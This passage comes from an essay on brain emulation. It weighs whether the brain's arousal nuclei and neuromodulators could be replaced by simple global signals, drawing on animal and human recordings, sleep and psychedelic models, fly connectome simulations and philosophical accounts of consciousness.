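Serotonin cells can also have opposite effects. Jing Ren and colleagues reported in 2018 that, in mice, dorsal raphe serotonin cells projecting to the amygdala and those projecting to the frontal cortex responded in opposite ways to unpleasant events. Experiments that activated or silenced the cells suggested that the amygdala group promotes anxious behaviour, while the frontal group helps a mouse keep trying to cope with a challenge. An emulation with a single serotonin level would raise or lower both effects together.

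Ohmura and Nagayasu (2025) review this and similar work in *Functional Diversity of Serotonin Neurons in the Dorsal and Median Raphe Nuclei*. They describe the dorsal raphe's effects on emotion as diverse and the median raphe's as more unified, and they warn against treating the serotonin system as one unit. If they are right, a single signal would be a better replacement for the median raphe than for the dorsal raphe.

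We can't tell how many signals are necessary by counting cell types. In *Molecular and anatomical organization of the dorsal raphe nucleus* (2019), Huang, Ochandarena and colleagues found at least 18 types of neuron in the mouse dorsal raphe, five of which make serotonin. Cells of different types could still fire together, and the noradrenaline cells that Su and colleagues studied often behaved differently from one another even though they formed a single genetic group.

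The evidence on acetylcholine is more mixed. *Theta-gamma coupling emerges from spatially heterogeneous cholinergic neuromodulation* shows recordings from four neighbouring sites in the prefrontal cortex where acetylcholine rose at different times. Other researchers had reported that acetylcholine signals in different parts of the cortex become less alike when mice move. Collins and colleagues saw a similar effect between axons, but also between two segments of the same axon, so it was probably an imaging artefact. This doesn't directly refute the earlier report, which measured the activation of acetylcholine receptors, not calcium in axons.

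Uniform firing wouldn't guarantee uniform release, because other chemicals near an axon's endings can change how much transmitter each spike releases. Mice also have acetylcholine cells in the cortex, which adult primates seem to lack. When Collins and colleagues recorded these cells, fewer than half responded to a typical bout of whisker movement.

### One signal, different effects

Some regional differences arise in the target regions rather than in the nucleus. In *The neurovascular impulse response function differentially reflects intrinsic neuromodulation across cortical regions*, Rauscher, Fomin-Thunemann and colleagues (2026) imaged noradrenaline over the upper surface of the cortex in awake mice. Noradrenaline changed very similarly throughout, but it was much more strongly related to blood volume in some regions than in others.

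Predictions of blood volume from neurons' calcium alone had an average correlation of 0.32 with the measurements. Adding a single noradrenaline time course, with a separate weight for each point on the cortex, raised the correlation to 0.60. This improvement fits a receptor-weighted signal well. But the weights describe how blood vessels respond, so a builder would need to measure noradrenaline's effect on neurons separately.

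The effect of a neuromodulator can also depend on what a circuit is already doing. Physiologists have studied this closely in the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of fewer than thirty neurons that controls how the stomach chews and filters food. In 1989 Michael Nusbaum and Eve Marder reported that stimulating a neuron that releases the peptide proctolin sped up a slow filtering rhythm but had little effect on a fast one.

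A global setting can reproduce this kind of dependence. Suppose two neurons each have a gain of 20 and a threshold of 0.5, and their inputs are 0.4 and 0.8. Lowering both thresholds to 0.4 raises the first neuron's output from 0.12 to 0.50, while the second's stays above 0.99. The crab experiment is therefore compatible with a simple signal acting on a detailed circuit. It rules out replacing the circuit's response with a fixed correction, such as "proctolin adds half a cycle per second".

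Second transmitters are harder to represent with a simple signal. In 1999 Dawn Blitz and colleagues showed that three kinds of neuron in the crab all release proctolin but produce different stomach rhythms. Each kind also releases its own combination of other transmitters. The amount of proctolin alone was not enough to predict the rhythm.

Mammalian arousal cells release mixtures too. Some dopamine cells in the dorsal raphe also release glutamate, according to *Role of the Dorsal Raphe Nucleus in Pain Processing*. *Neuropeptides as transmitters and regulators of the locus coeruleus noradrenergic system* reviews the peptides that noradrenaline cells make. Neurons generally need to fire faster to release peptides than to release small transmitters, so the mixture can change with the firing rate. A model could calculate the release of both from one firing rate, but each chemical would need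 its own release rule and its own effects on the target cells.

### Fast signals in people

The most direct human evidence comes from patients who were awake during brain surgery. In *Sub-second Dopamine and Serotonin Signaling in Human Striatum during Perceptual Decision-Making*, Bang, Kishida and colleagues (2020) measured dopamine and serotonin ten times a second in five people with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor. The patients watched moving dots and judged their direction relative to a line that appeared afterwards.

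In three patients, serotonin in the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, rose briefly when the motion was hard to make out and fell briefly when it was clear. Dopamine showed no such consistent effect. In a fourth patient, both chemicals tracked unexpected sequences of easy and hard trials, and in the fifth, whose electrode was in the putamen, both tracked the time of the decision. Three patterns of results in five patients are only preliminary evidence about what the signals mean, but they show that serotonin and dopamine can change within a single decision.

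A slow feedback signal would miss such changes. With a time constant of ten seconds, m moves only 5 per cent of the way to a new level in half a second. Shortening the time constant to 0.2 seconds raises this to 92 per cent. Supplying the right input is harder than fixing the speed, because the serotonin signal seems to depend on how clearly the person can see the dots, not just on how alert they are.

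One chemical may also have different effects depending on how quickly its level changes. *Sub-second and multi-second dopamine dynamics underlie variability in human time perception* reports that brief rises in dopamine in the striatum accompanied underestimates of an interval's length, while slower falls accompanied less precise judgements. A model that kept only the average dopamine level would lose the brief rises.

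### What each replacement would miss

These findings rule out different things for each replacement a builder might choose:

| Replacement | What it could still reproduce | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed setting | One steady waking state | Changes in arousal from second to second |
| Signal on a timetable | Regular sleep and waking | Changes that depend on events |
| Feedback signal for each chemical | A shared rise and fall with arousal | Regional differences in the effect of the same release |
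| Receptor-weighted feedback signal | Different effects of the same release | Release in one region without release in another |
| Several channels per nucleus | Separate signals to the amygdala and prefrontal cortex | Differences between cells within a channel |
| Every neuron | Differences in when individual cells fire | Second transmitters and local control of release, unless the model adds them |

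Wakefulness probably needs the least detail. Most of the evidence for separate signals comes from animals and people who were already awake and were choosing, learning or responding to a threat. None of it shows that an animal needs separate signals to stay awake. A few coordinated feedback signals might be enough if they act on the right targets and the model also replaces the glutamate cells that may be essential for waking.

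Learning and particular emotions are more likely to need several channels. The rodent experiments measured freezing, choices and other behaviour, so they don't show that separate channels are necessary for fear or anxiety to be felt. But they suggest how a single signal could distort an emulation's emotions. If a tone that now means safety raised noradrenaline in the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex together, it could strengthen the old fear while also helping to extinguish it. The emulation might become frightened as easily as the original person, but take much longer to stop being afraid.

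## What have brain models with global settings reproduced?

Modellers have been replacing arousal nuclei with a few global settings for more than twenty years. Most were studying sleep or drugs, and changing settings was easier than simulating a brainstem. Their models show how much these settings can reproduce when the rest of the model is fairly detailed.

### Putting a model cortex to sleep

Hill and Tononi (2005), in *Modeling sleep and wakefulness in the thalamocortical system*, simulated parts of two visual areas of the cortex and the thalamic cells connected to them. According to the Fields Institute's *Wakefulness and Sleep*, the model represents a cat's visual system with about 65,000 neurons and 6 million connections. It contains no arousal nuclei. In its waking mode, the neurons fired irregularly and responded selectively to visual stimuli, such as lines at particular angles. When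 Hill and Tononi changed the settings to represent the shift in neuromodulators during sleep, the neurons began to fire and fall silent together, in slow waves much like those of real cortex.

Hill and Tononi triggered their model's transition from waking to sleep with a single change, raising the conductance of the potassium leak channels. This conductance determines how easily potassium escapes from a resting cell. The more that escapes, the further the cell is from its firing threshold. In a living brain, acetylcholine and other neuromodulators keep many of these channels closed during waking.

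Krishnan, Chauvette and colleagues (2016), in *Cellular and neurochemical basis of sleep stages in the thalamocortical network*, reproduced a whole sleep cycle in a model with only 800 neurons, 600 in the cortex and 200 in the thalamus. They changed four properties. The first three rows of the table give multiples of the waking value, and the last row covers channels that help thalamic cells fire rhythmically.

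| Setting | Waking | Light sleep (N2) | Deep sleep (N3) | REM sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium leak in cortical cells | 1 | 1.25 | 1.8 | 0.85 |
| Strength of excitatory synapses on cortical cells | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Strength of inhibitory synapses | 1 | 1.15 | 1.3 | 0.75 |
| Voltage at which the thalamic channels are half active | −67 mV | −72 mV | −73 mV | −75 mV |

Acetylcholine controls the first two settings, GABA the third and histamine the fourth. The effect of the first on a resting cell is easy to work out. If the cell has a potassium leak g₁ that pulls its voltage towards E₁, and another leak g₂ that pulls it towards E₂, it settles at

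V = (g₁E₁ + g₂E₂) / (g₁ + g₂)

For the main cortical cells, Krishnan and colleagues use 0.007 for g₁ and 0.023 for g₂. If E₁ is −95 millivolts and E₂ is −65, the cell rests at −72. Multiplying g₁ by 1.8 lowers the resting potential to about −75.6 millivolts.

A voltage drop of less than four millivolts does not cause slow waves by itself. When the researchers raised only the potassium leak, the simulated cortex fell silent, and when they strengthened only the excitatory synapses, it stayed active. With both changes, idle neurons were harder to activate, but those that fired were more likely to make their neighbours fire. The cortex then alternated between silence and mass firing about every one or two seconds, as it does in deep sleep.

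The other stages also resembled recordings. In the waking state, the main cortical cells fired irregularly, two or three times a second, and returned to this pattern after a brief pulse to the thalamus. Light sleep produced spindles at 7 to 15 cycles per second, which the epilepsy patients' isolated cortex had lacked. In REM sleep, the activity was mostly irregular, with brief local bursts like the alpha rhythms people sometimes show at this stage.

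The effects also depended on where the chemicals changed. Spindles appeared when acetylcholine and histamine fell in the thalamus, but not when the researchers changed only the cortex. The step from light to deep sleep required acetylcholine to fall in the cortex. One level of each chemical was still enough for the whole model, because each type of cell responded to it differently. For example, less acetylcholine weakens the potassium leak in the reticular cells of the thalamus but strengthens it elsewhere.

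Krishnan and colleagues also checked whether they had left out anything important. They let acetylcholine and histamine act on three more of the cells' currents, and the sleep stages looked much the same. When they kept these extra effects but fixed the original four properties, the model never left its waking state. Anyone building a brain emulation needs this kind of evidence before leaving details out, although the evidence here covers only the brain's rhythms.

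The model was less useful for making predictions about particular species. In cats, and less consistently in mice, spindles and slow waves tended to be strong at the same time. In a human patient with electrodes on the surface of the brain, one tended to be strong when the other was weak. The model reproduced the animal pattern with acetylcholine in deep sleep at 75 per cent of its waking level, and the human pattern with it at 45 per cent. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that acetylcholine may fall further in sleeping people than in sleeping animals. But they chose both levels to match the recordings, so this explanation remains a guess until someone measures acetylcholine in sleeping people.

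Their simulation of the anaesthetic propofol is more persuasive. Propofol makes inhibitory currents last longer, but in the model this produced the slow waves and faster rhythms of anaesthesia only when acetylcholine and histamine were also reduced. This fits the finding that raising acetylcholine with physostigmine can restore consciousness under propofol.

In all these simulations, the researchers scheduled the changes in settings. A pulse to the thalamus during simulated light sleep could trigger a spindle, but it could not have woken the network, because the network's activity had no effect on its settings. The simulated waking state is also only a pattern of activity, and a similar pattern can occur without waking behavior. The rats that received carbachol in the parietal cortex had a wake-like EEG but lay still.

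Larger models use much the same method. *Emergent effects of synaptic connectivity on the dynamics* describes a model of the human cortex and thalamus that moves from waking to sleep when seven numbers change, three of which set potassium leaks. *Awake alpha bursting emerges as the dynamic working state* notes that lowering a potassium conductance reproduces only one of acetylcholine's many effects, and that glutamate can have the same effect through its slower receptors. The conductance value in the model therefore represents a change in the cell that more than one chemical can cause.

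### A receptor map for LSD

Whole-brain models of psychedelic drugs are coarser than the sleep models because they represent each region by the average activity of its neurons. But they let a chemical's effect vary by region, so researchers can use them to test whether a receptor-weighted signal works better than a uniform one.

LSD produces its hallucinations mainly by activating the serotonin 2A receptor. Deco, Cruzat and colleagues (2018), in *Whole-Brain Multimodal Neuroimaging Model Using Serotonin Receptor Maps Explains Non-linear Functional Effects*, modelled brain scans of healthy volunteers who had taken LSD or a placebo. They divided the brain into 90 regions and connected them according to scans of the large fibre bundles. Two numbers control the model. G multiplies the strength of every connection between regions, and s sets how much the receptors change each region's gain. They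 took the receptor density of each region from scans of 210 other people.

The researchers first fitted the model to the placebo scans with s at zero and found that a G of 2.1 worked best. They then kept G at that value and raised s. The model matched the LSD scans best when s was about 0.2. Raising s only worsened the match to the placebo scans, so the improvement was specific to the LSD scans.

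To score a match, they divided each scan into overlapping stretches of 30 images and calculated which regions' activity rose and fell together in each stretch. Then they compared every stretch with every other. The score measures how closely the spread of these similarities in the model matches the spread in the scans. It reflects how much the brain's patterns change over time but not which regions make up the patterns, so two brains could get a perfect score even if different regions were active together in each.

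In control tests, the model matched best with the real 2A receptor map. When Deco and colleagues reassigned the 90 densities to regions at random, 200 times, the match became significantly worse. Maps of three other serotonin receptors, and of the protein that takes serotonin back into cells, did worse than the 2A map but better than giving every region the same density.

These results support weighting a signal by receptor density, but the shuffled maps were at a disadvantage because s stayed at the value that suited the real map. A fairer test would have found the best s for each shuffled map. LSD is also easier to imitate than a nucleus such as the dorsal raphe. The drug reaches the whole brain through the blood, so where it acts probably depends mostly on where the receptors are. The dorsal raphe releases serotonin from particular fibres at particular times, and its cells don't all respond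 alike.

*Transcriptomics-informed large-scale cortical model captures topography of pharmacological neuroimaging effects of LSD* describes a similar model that estimates the receptor's location from gene activity. The model reproduced where in the cortex LSD strengthens or weakens the links between regions. But Lawn, Howard and colleagues (2023) report in *From neurotransmitters to networks* that gene activity matches this receptor's location only weakly in the cortex and not at all in the regions below it. Models using two rather different maps of the same receptor have therefore both given good results, though on different measures, so a good result doesn't prove that a map is right.

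An emulation would also need many receptor maps at once, and Lawn and colleagues say that modelling several receptor systems together is still difficult. Even a map for each receptor might be too coarse. Gendra (2024) used another whole-brain model to explain why psychedelics weaken alpha waves and strengthen the faster gamma waves. It attributed both changes mainly to 2A receptors on excitatory cells in the deep layers of the cortex. If that is right, the builder would need the receptor's density in each layer as well as in each region.

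### Letting serotonin respond to the brain

In the LSD model, s stays the same throughout a scan. Kringelbach and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic coupling of whole-brain neuronal and neurotransmitter systems*, modelled the effects of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, which activates the same receptor as LSD. They linked a model of brain activity to a model of serotonin release, so that each continually affected the other. This combines a feedback signal with a receptor map and is the most complete of the replacements described here.

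The link seems to have been essential, since the simulated psilocybin had little impact without it, according to Medical Xpress' *Using a biophysically realistic whole-brain model to explain impact of psilocybin* (2020).

This test doesn't settle whether to use a feedback signal or a fixed setting, because cutting the link stops serotonin from affecting the brain at all, as well as from changing in response to it. The useful comparison is with a model in which serotonin still acts on every region but stays at its average level. Deco and colleagues matched their LSD scans without any feedback. The two models concern different drugs and different volunteers, so they don't contradict each other, but together they leave it uncertain how much feedback adds over a few minutes in a scanner.

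### Flies and mice

The models that come closest to emulating a whole brain mostly leave neuromodulation out. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of the fruit fly's brain based on a complete wiring diagram, with more than 125,000 neurons. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how simple it is. Every neuron has the same resting voltage, threshold, time constant and synaptic delay. The effect of neuron j on neuron i is

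w × Aᵢⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from j to i, with a minus sign if they are inhibitory. The constant w is the same for every connection in the brain, and Shiu and colleagues found its value by trial and error.

The model nevertheless reproduces some simple behaviour. Activating its sugar-sensing neurons triggers the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed. Because the model has only one fitted number, w, this suggests that the wiring accounts for much of a fly's reflexes. But w represents synaptic strength in general, not any neuromodulator, and it never changes. A hungry fly responds to weaker sugar than a well-fed one does. The model can't reproduce this difference because nothing in it represents hunger.

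In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a brain model of this kind to a simulated fly body. A body lets an emulation control movement, but a feedback signal would also need internal states to respond to, such as energy reserves that run down.

The next advance was a wiring map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced in September 2026. Google made the map with the Janelia research campus and others, and the announcement called it the largest brain map to date. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which makes it easier to connect a simulated brain to a simulated body. Within days, people had posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games, trading cryptocurrency and controlling a robot.

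Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most did not run all the way from sensation to movement through the fly's own wiring. The creator of the fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, said that it had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, a trainable program added on top of the wiring produced most of the behavior. Mineault also asserts that virtual fly brains are not conscious. The findings about the code are a good reason not to treat the game-playing as evidence of a mind, but they can't show that the simulated network feels nothing.

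In late 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers reported a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. It covers only the cortex and so leaves out the arousal nuclei. Making it sleep and wake would require adding settings like those of Krishnan and colleagues.

Zanichelli and colleagues find the same gap across the field, with neuromodulation "still largely omitted from models". They also list neuromodulators among the features whose importance for a faithful emulation nobody yet understands. Researchers have little reason to collect expensive data on neuromodulation until they know whether it matters, but they need that data to build the models that would show whether it does. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to start with worms, fish larvae and flies, recording activity, wiring and molecules in the same animals, and to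 find out there which details an emulation can omit.

### How modellers judge success

Each group of modellers judges success by its own standard. A sleep model succeeds if it produces the right rhythms, a drug model if its activity varies over time or across the cortex as it does in brain scans, and a fly model if the right motor neurons fire. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* compares twelve landmark simulations and finds that they represent connectivity well but have had little testing against behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues want common standards that would include tests of behaviour in a simulated body and of responses to controlled disturbances, which would expose models with a fixed global setting.

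No model described here includes a test that could detect experience, and the LSD scans show why a close match to brain activity isn't enough. Deco and colleagues chose scans in which the volunteers were listening to music, because LSD strengthens people's emotional response to music and can fill them with wonder. With s at 0.2, the model matched the changing activity of brains in that state, but its score would have been the same whether or not it felt any wonder.

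The LSD model based on gene activity goes a little further. When fitted to individual volunteers, it captured differences in brain activity related to how much their consciousness had changed. This links the model's settings to human experience, but only because the volunteers could describe what LSD was doing to them. Even simulations built around a theory of consciousness, such as the global workspace models of Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, can show only that a network has the kind of activity the theory requires. Whether that activity is enough for experience depends on whether the theory is true.

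## What does it mean to say that the brainstem only enables consciousness?

Many neuroscientists who look for consciousness in the cortex think the arousal nuclei matter only because the cortex cannot work without them. Christof Koch calls these nuclei "enablers" but not "content-providers", in a passage that Solms quotes. If Koch is right, an emulation could do without the nuclei as long as something else enabled its cortex to work.

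Solms rejects this view, but illustrates it in the Mind Matters transcript by comparing the brain to a television. A television has to be plugged in, but the programmes don't come from the socket. The comparison also makes the power supply look easy to replace, since a television works just as well from a generator. But the socket is more like a fixed setting than like the brain's arousal nuclei, because what an animal perceives affects those nuclei, while a programme has no effect on the socket. For example, almost all the locus coeruleus cells that Su and colleagues recorded in mice fired more just after a cue to choose.

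### Enabling conditions and constituents

An enabling condition for an experience must be in place for the experience to occur but is not part of the experience itself, whereas a constituent is. For example, the blood supply to the visual cortex is an enabling condition for seeing red. The neural activity that makes the experience one of red rather than green is an obvious candidate for a constituent.

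In 1979 the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker drew a similar distinction between the core realisation of a mental state and its total realisation. Chalmers (2000), in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, adapted this to the brain. The total correlate of an experience includes every physical process the experience requires, so it is sufficient by itself. The core correlate is the smaller set of processes that accompany the experience as long as the rest of the brain is working normally. The processes in the total correlate that are not in the core correlate are background conditions.

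Block (2005), in *Two neural correlates of consciousness*, describes the core slightly differently, as the part of the total that distinguishes one conscious state from another. One of his examples is seeing motion. The visual area MT/V5 is active when people see something move. Magnetic pulses to it disrupt the illusion of movement that follows staring at a moving pattern, and damage to it on both sides of the brain can leave people unable to see motion. Block thinks the core is probably activity in this area that loops to and from earlier visual areas. He adds that nobody would expect the same activity to be an experience of motion in a piece of cortex in a bottle. The isolated cortex of the children who had hemispherotomies is about the closest medical equivalent, and it produced sleep-like slow waves.

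Under Block's definition, what belongs to the core depends on which experiences we compare. Someone who looks at a red wall and then a green one is equally awake for both, so the arousal nuclei belong to the background. If we compare waking with dreaming, the activity of these nuclei is one of the main differences, so it belongs to the core. Chalmers treats overall conditions like waking and dreaming as conscious states with their own neural correlates. His example is a theory by Allan Hobson that represents the brain's neurochemical levels as a point in a three-dimensional space, with different regions for waking, REM sleep and non-REM sleep.

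The same nuclei can therefore be background for seeing red and core for being awake, so the claim that they only enable consciousness is incomplete until we know which experiences it covers. For affect, we can compare two people who see the same thing, one calmly and the other in terror. Their arousal systems would differ a good deal, but that alone doesn't show whether the difference is part of the terror or one of its causes.

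Being necessary for something is also different from being a constituent of it. *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle* (Mckilliam, 2024) gives the example of a candle, which can't burn without oxygen, though we normally treat the oxygen in the room as a background condition and not as part of the flame. The paper also argues that something can be a constituent without being necessary. On this view, the prefrontal cortex may be part of the mechanism of consciousness even if people can be conscious without it. The same could be true of noradrenaline. People born unable to make it are conscious, so consciousness doesn't require it, but it might still be part of alertness or fear in everyone else. The lesion experiments are therefore better evidence about which losses consciousness can survive than about what constitutes it.

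### An argument for replacing the nuclei

The case for a simple replacement rests on three premises:

1. The arousal systems only set the level of consciousness.
2. The cortex supplies all of its content.
3. If something only sets the level, a builder can replace it with anything that has the same effect on the cortex.

If the arousal systems only set the level of consciousness and supply none of its content, a simple signal could replace them without any loss of experience, provided that it had the same effect on the cortex. But if they also supply some of the content, a replacement that reproduced the level might leave that content out.

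### Is there a level to set?

Doctors often measure the level of consciousness with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which adds together scores for eye opening (1 to 4), speech (1 to 5) and movement (1 to 6). A patient who opens their eyes spontaneously, makes no sound and pulls away from a painful stimulus scores 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. Another patient who opens their eyes only when hurt, moans, and reaches towards the painful spot scores 2 + 2 + 5 = 9. The total is convenient for following one patient from hour to hour, but it seems a poor reason to conclude that these two patients have the same amount of consciousness.

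In 2016 Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued that no single scale of this kind could work. One person can be conscious of more things than another, or be able to do more with what they are conscious of, but it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be more conscious. Overall states of consciousness also differ in several ways, so it isn't always clear which is higher. A dreamer may have detailed, vivid experiences and almost no control over them, while a minimally conscious patient may sometimes obey a command but have much sparser experiences. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen suggested describing such states along several dimensions, including which kinds of content can become conscious and how far a person can use that content in thought and action.

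This is a good objection to representing all arousal with a single number, m, but not to using several. Hobson's space has three dimensions, and Krishnan and colleagues moved their model through the stages of sleep by changing four properties of its cells.

A person may also feel a change in the level of arousal. Being drowsy feels different from being alert, even to someone looking at the same wall and thinking about the same thing. If the nuclei produce that difference directly, they do more than set a level. A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that the cortex detects its own sluggishness and the heaviness of the eyelids, and represents these as drowsiness. The feeling would then be another content supplied by the cortex. But a model cortex with a fixed arousal setting would have no changes of arousal to detect, so it might never feel itself growing tired or waking up.

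### Does the cortex supply all the content?

Some of the best evidence that the cortex determines the content of consciousness comes from monkey experiments by Nikos Logothetis and colleagues, which Chalmers describes in simplified form. The researchers trained monkeys to press one bar when they saw horizontal stripes and another when they saw vertical ones, then showed a different pattern to each eye. People in this situation usually see one pattern for a while and then the other, and the monkeys' choices suggested that they did too. In the primary visual cortex, many cells tuned to the unreported pattern kept firing. In the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of visual processing, nearly all the active cells matched the reported pattern.

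But the monkeys were awake throughout. Because their arousal stayed constant, it can't explain why they saw first one pattern and then the other, so we can't tell from the experiment whether arousal contributes to the experience. Chalmers acknowledges a general version of this problem. A core correlate accompanies an experience only across a limited range of cases, and researchers have to decide what to hold constant within that range. If they always hold arousal constant, they will always classify it as background.

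Evidence about vision may not apply to affect either. Coppola (2023), in *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*, finds that electrical stimulation below the cortex tends to change experience more drastically than stimulation of the cortex itself. In one adult, stimulating the left substantia nigra, a midbrain region with many dopamine cells, brought on major depression. Coppola points out that stimulating one region changes others connected to it, so the depression could still have arisen in the cortex. But the claim that the cortex supplies all the content requires evidence that it did, which experiments with striped patterns can't provide.

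A conscious experience also involves more than level and content. The fusiform face area, a patch of cortex that represents faces, is among the best candidates for a core correlate. But the brain can represent things unconsciously even when the person is fully awake, so activity in such an area may not be enough for an experience of a face. Something else has to make the represented content conscious. Mckilliam notes that Hohwy and Bayne call this the "non-differentiating" correlate, since it is the same whatever the experience is about. Some researchers look for it in the prefrontal cortex and others in feedback among sensory areas. If the arousal systems contributed to it, they would have a role that is missing from the argument for replacement.

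### What counts as the same effect on the cortex?

If the arousal systems only set the level, then experience depends on them only through their effects on the cortex, and any replacement with the same effects would leave experience unchanged. This step of the argument is hard to dispute.

Building a signal that has the same effect is much harder. The signal must reproduce what happens in every region and at every moment, and also what would have happened if events had gone differently. A replayed recording of m fails this last requirement. A constant signal may be wrong even for a minute of rest. The argument therefore supports a good replacement, but it doesn't justify a crude one unless the builder shows that the differences don't matter.

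If the brainstem nuclei are constituents of consciousness, an emulation whose cortex matches the original perfectly might still leave something out. Replacement could still be possible, because a nucleus might contribute something very simple, such as a general feeling of tension that varies only in strength, and one number might then be enough. But the builder would have to reproduce the relevant activity of the nucleus itself as well as its effects elsewhere.

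### Testing for constituents

In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether something is part of the mechanism behind a phenomenon. Researchers should be able to change the phenomenon by intervening on the part, and change the part by intervening on the phenomenon. For example, when rats find their way through a familiar maze, activity in the hippocampus changes, and when researchers inhibit the hippocampus, the rats do worse in the maze. This suggests that the hippocampus is part of the mechanism of spatial memory and not just a cause of it.

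The locus coeruleus seems to pass this test for alertness. Silencing it slightly reduces waking, and startling an animal makes locus coeruleus cells fire. But oxygen also passes the test for a candle flame, because removing the oxygen puts out the flame and lighting the candle uses up oxygen. Craver avoids this result by requiring the part to lie within the whole. That is easy to check for a candle, but the disagreement about experience is over whether the whole includes the brainstem, so applying the requirement means assuming an answer to that question.

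The test can also miss real parts. Mckilliam's example is myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up signals along an axon. Myelin is plausibly part of how the axon works, and removing it slows the signals, but sending a signal doesn't detectably change the myelin.

Consciousness adds another difficulty because nobody can change an experience directly. To make someone afraid, an experimenter has to use a threat, a drug or an electrode, any of which may affect the locus coeruleus independently of the fear. If the experience consists of neural activity, the problem is worse, because changing the experience means changing some of that activity. The experimenter then can't change one alone and observe the effect on the other. Hohwy and Bayne discussed how to separate constituents from causes and confounds in a 2015 chapter, and philosophers are still working on the problem. Baumgartner and Casini,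 in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, report that mutual manipulability met decisive criticism. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, offer a revised account based on matching experiments in the two directions.

Mckilliam still considers the test a useful guide, and illustrates it with the parts of a car. The starter motor gets the engine running, but pressing the accelerator afterwards doesn't affect it, so it helps cause the wheels to turn but isn't part of what keeps them turning. A turbocharger is harder to classify, because it is driven by the engine's exhaust and forces more air into the engine, yet a car can run without one. The arousal nuclei seem more like a turbocharger than a starter motor, since they keep affecting the cortex after the animal wakes, and activity elsewhere in the brain keeps affecting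 them.

Klein, Hohwy and Bayne, in *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, propose that researchers look for "difference makers", things that change consciousness when someone changes them, instead of neural correlates. Mckilliam develops the idea with a radio. Cutting the mains silences the radio but also turns off the fridge and the lights. The radio's own switch affects only the radio but has just two positions, while the volume knob has many, each producing a different volume. This may be a more practical way for someone building an emulation to classify the nuclei, because experiments can show how specific and how fine-grained their effects are. If turning a nucleus up and down only switched experience on and off, a single number could probably replace it. If it changed fear without changing vision, or gave fear a different character at each level, the emulation would have to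 reproduce those effects too.

### What theories of consciousness imply

Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when neurons with long-range connections make it available throughout the brain. In 2005 Dehaene and Changeux simulated a simplified workspace of linked cortical and thalamic cells, using one number to represent all the ascending input from the arousal nuclei. When this number passed a precise threshold, the network began producing fast rhythms without any stimulus. In the active network, one group of long-range neurons could suddenly start firing together and suppress the others, which Dehaene and Changeux call ignition. An ignited group could block the response to an outside stimulus, much as someone lost in thought can fail to notice something obvious.

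A small calculation shows how one number can have such an effect. Suppose that a group of neurons excites itself, so that the input to its gain curve is

I = 0.5 × output + m

where m is the ascending input, the gain is 20 and the threshold is 0.5. At m = 0.1, activity dies away however strongly a stimulus starts it. At m = 0.2, a brief stimulus that pushes the output above about 0.67 leaves it at 0.98 after the stimulus has gone, while the effect of a weaker stimulus fades. At m = 0.4, the group ignites with no stimulus at all.

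The value of m determines whether a content can ignite, but not which content does. This is close to Koch's division of labour. If the workspace theory is correct, a feedback signal that kept m in the right range might be enough to make an emulation conscious. Affect would probably take more, because the theory connects the workspace to systems that assess whether things are good or bad, and some neuromodulators seem to carry such assessments, as dopamine does with the reward prediction error. An emulation that kept only m would lack some of the information that the workspace is supposed to share.

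Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the brain represents itself as being in that state. In 2017 Joseph LeDoux and Richard Brown applied this idea to emotion, arguing that circuits below the cortex can detect a threat and prepare the body to respond without any feeling, and that fear arises when cortical networks represent the person as being in danger. The arousal nuclei contribute to this representation, so a crude replacement might weaken the fear or change how it feels. But the emulation could still be afraid, since its cortex might represent danger and a pounding heart even if its arousal hadn't changed. Higher-order theorists disagree about whether representing a state that doesn't exist is enough for an experience. If it isn't, an emulation whose arousal hadn't really changed might only believe that it was afraid.

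Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi proposed and Koch supports, treats the arousal nuclei as even less important. It identifies consciousness with a physical system whose parts affect one another in a highly unified way. To find such a system, one holds everything outside a candidate system fixed in its actual state and calculates how the parts inside constrain one another's past and future. If the nuclei are outside the system, they are background conditions. A living brain's experience at a given moment would then be the same whether a nucleus or a pump maintained its noradrenaline, as long as everything inside the system was the same.

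This doesn't help someone who wants to build a conscious emulation on an ordinary computer. Integrated information theory applies to the physical machine, not to the brain that the program describes. An ordinary computer's circuits don't affect one another much as cortical neurons do, so according to the theory an emulation running on one would not be conscious, even if it included every cell of the brainstem. Under the theory, the choice between a detailed nucleus and a simple signal could affect consciousness only on hardware with physical connections like a brain's. Even then, the nuclei might be part of the conscious system, and finding out would require a calculation far too large for anyone to carry out for a whole brain.

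### Level and content in the same cell

All these accounts can separate the signal that sets the level of consciousness from the activity that carries its content. Work on the large pyramidal neurons of the cortex's fifth layer suggests that the two may meet inside single cells. Each neuron's cell body lies deep in the cortex, and a long dendrite, a branch that receives signals, reaches up to the surface. Sensory signals arrive mostly near the cell body, and feedback from other regions mostly at the far end of the dendrite.

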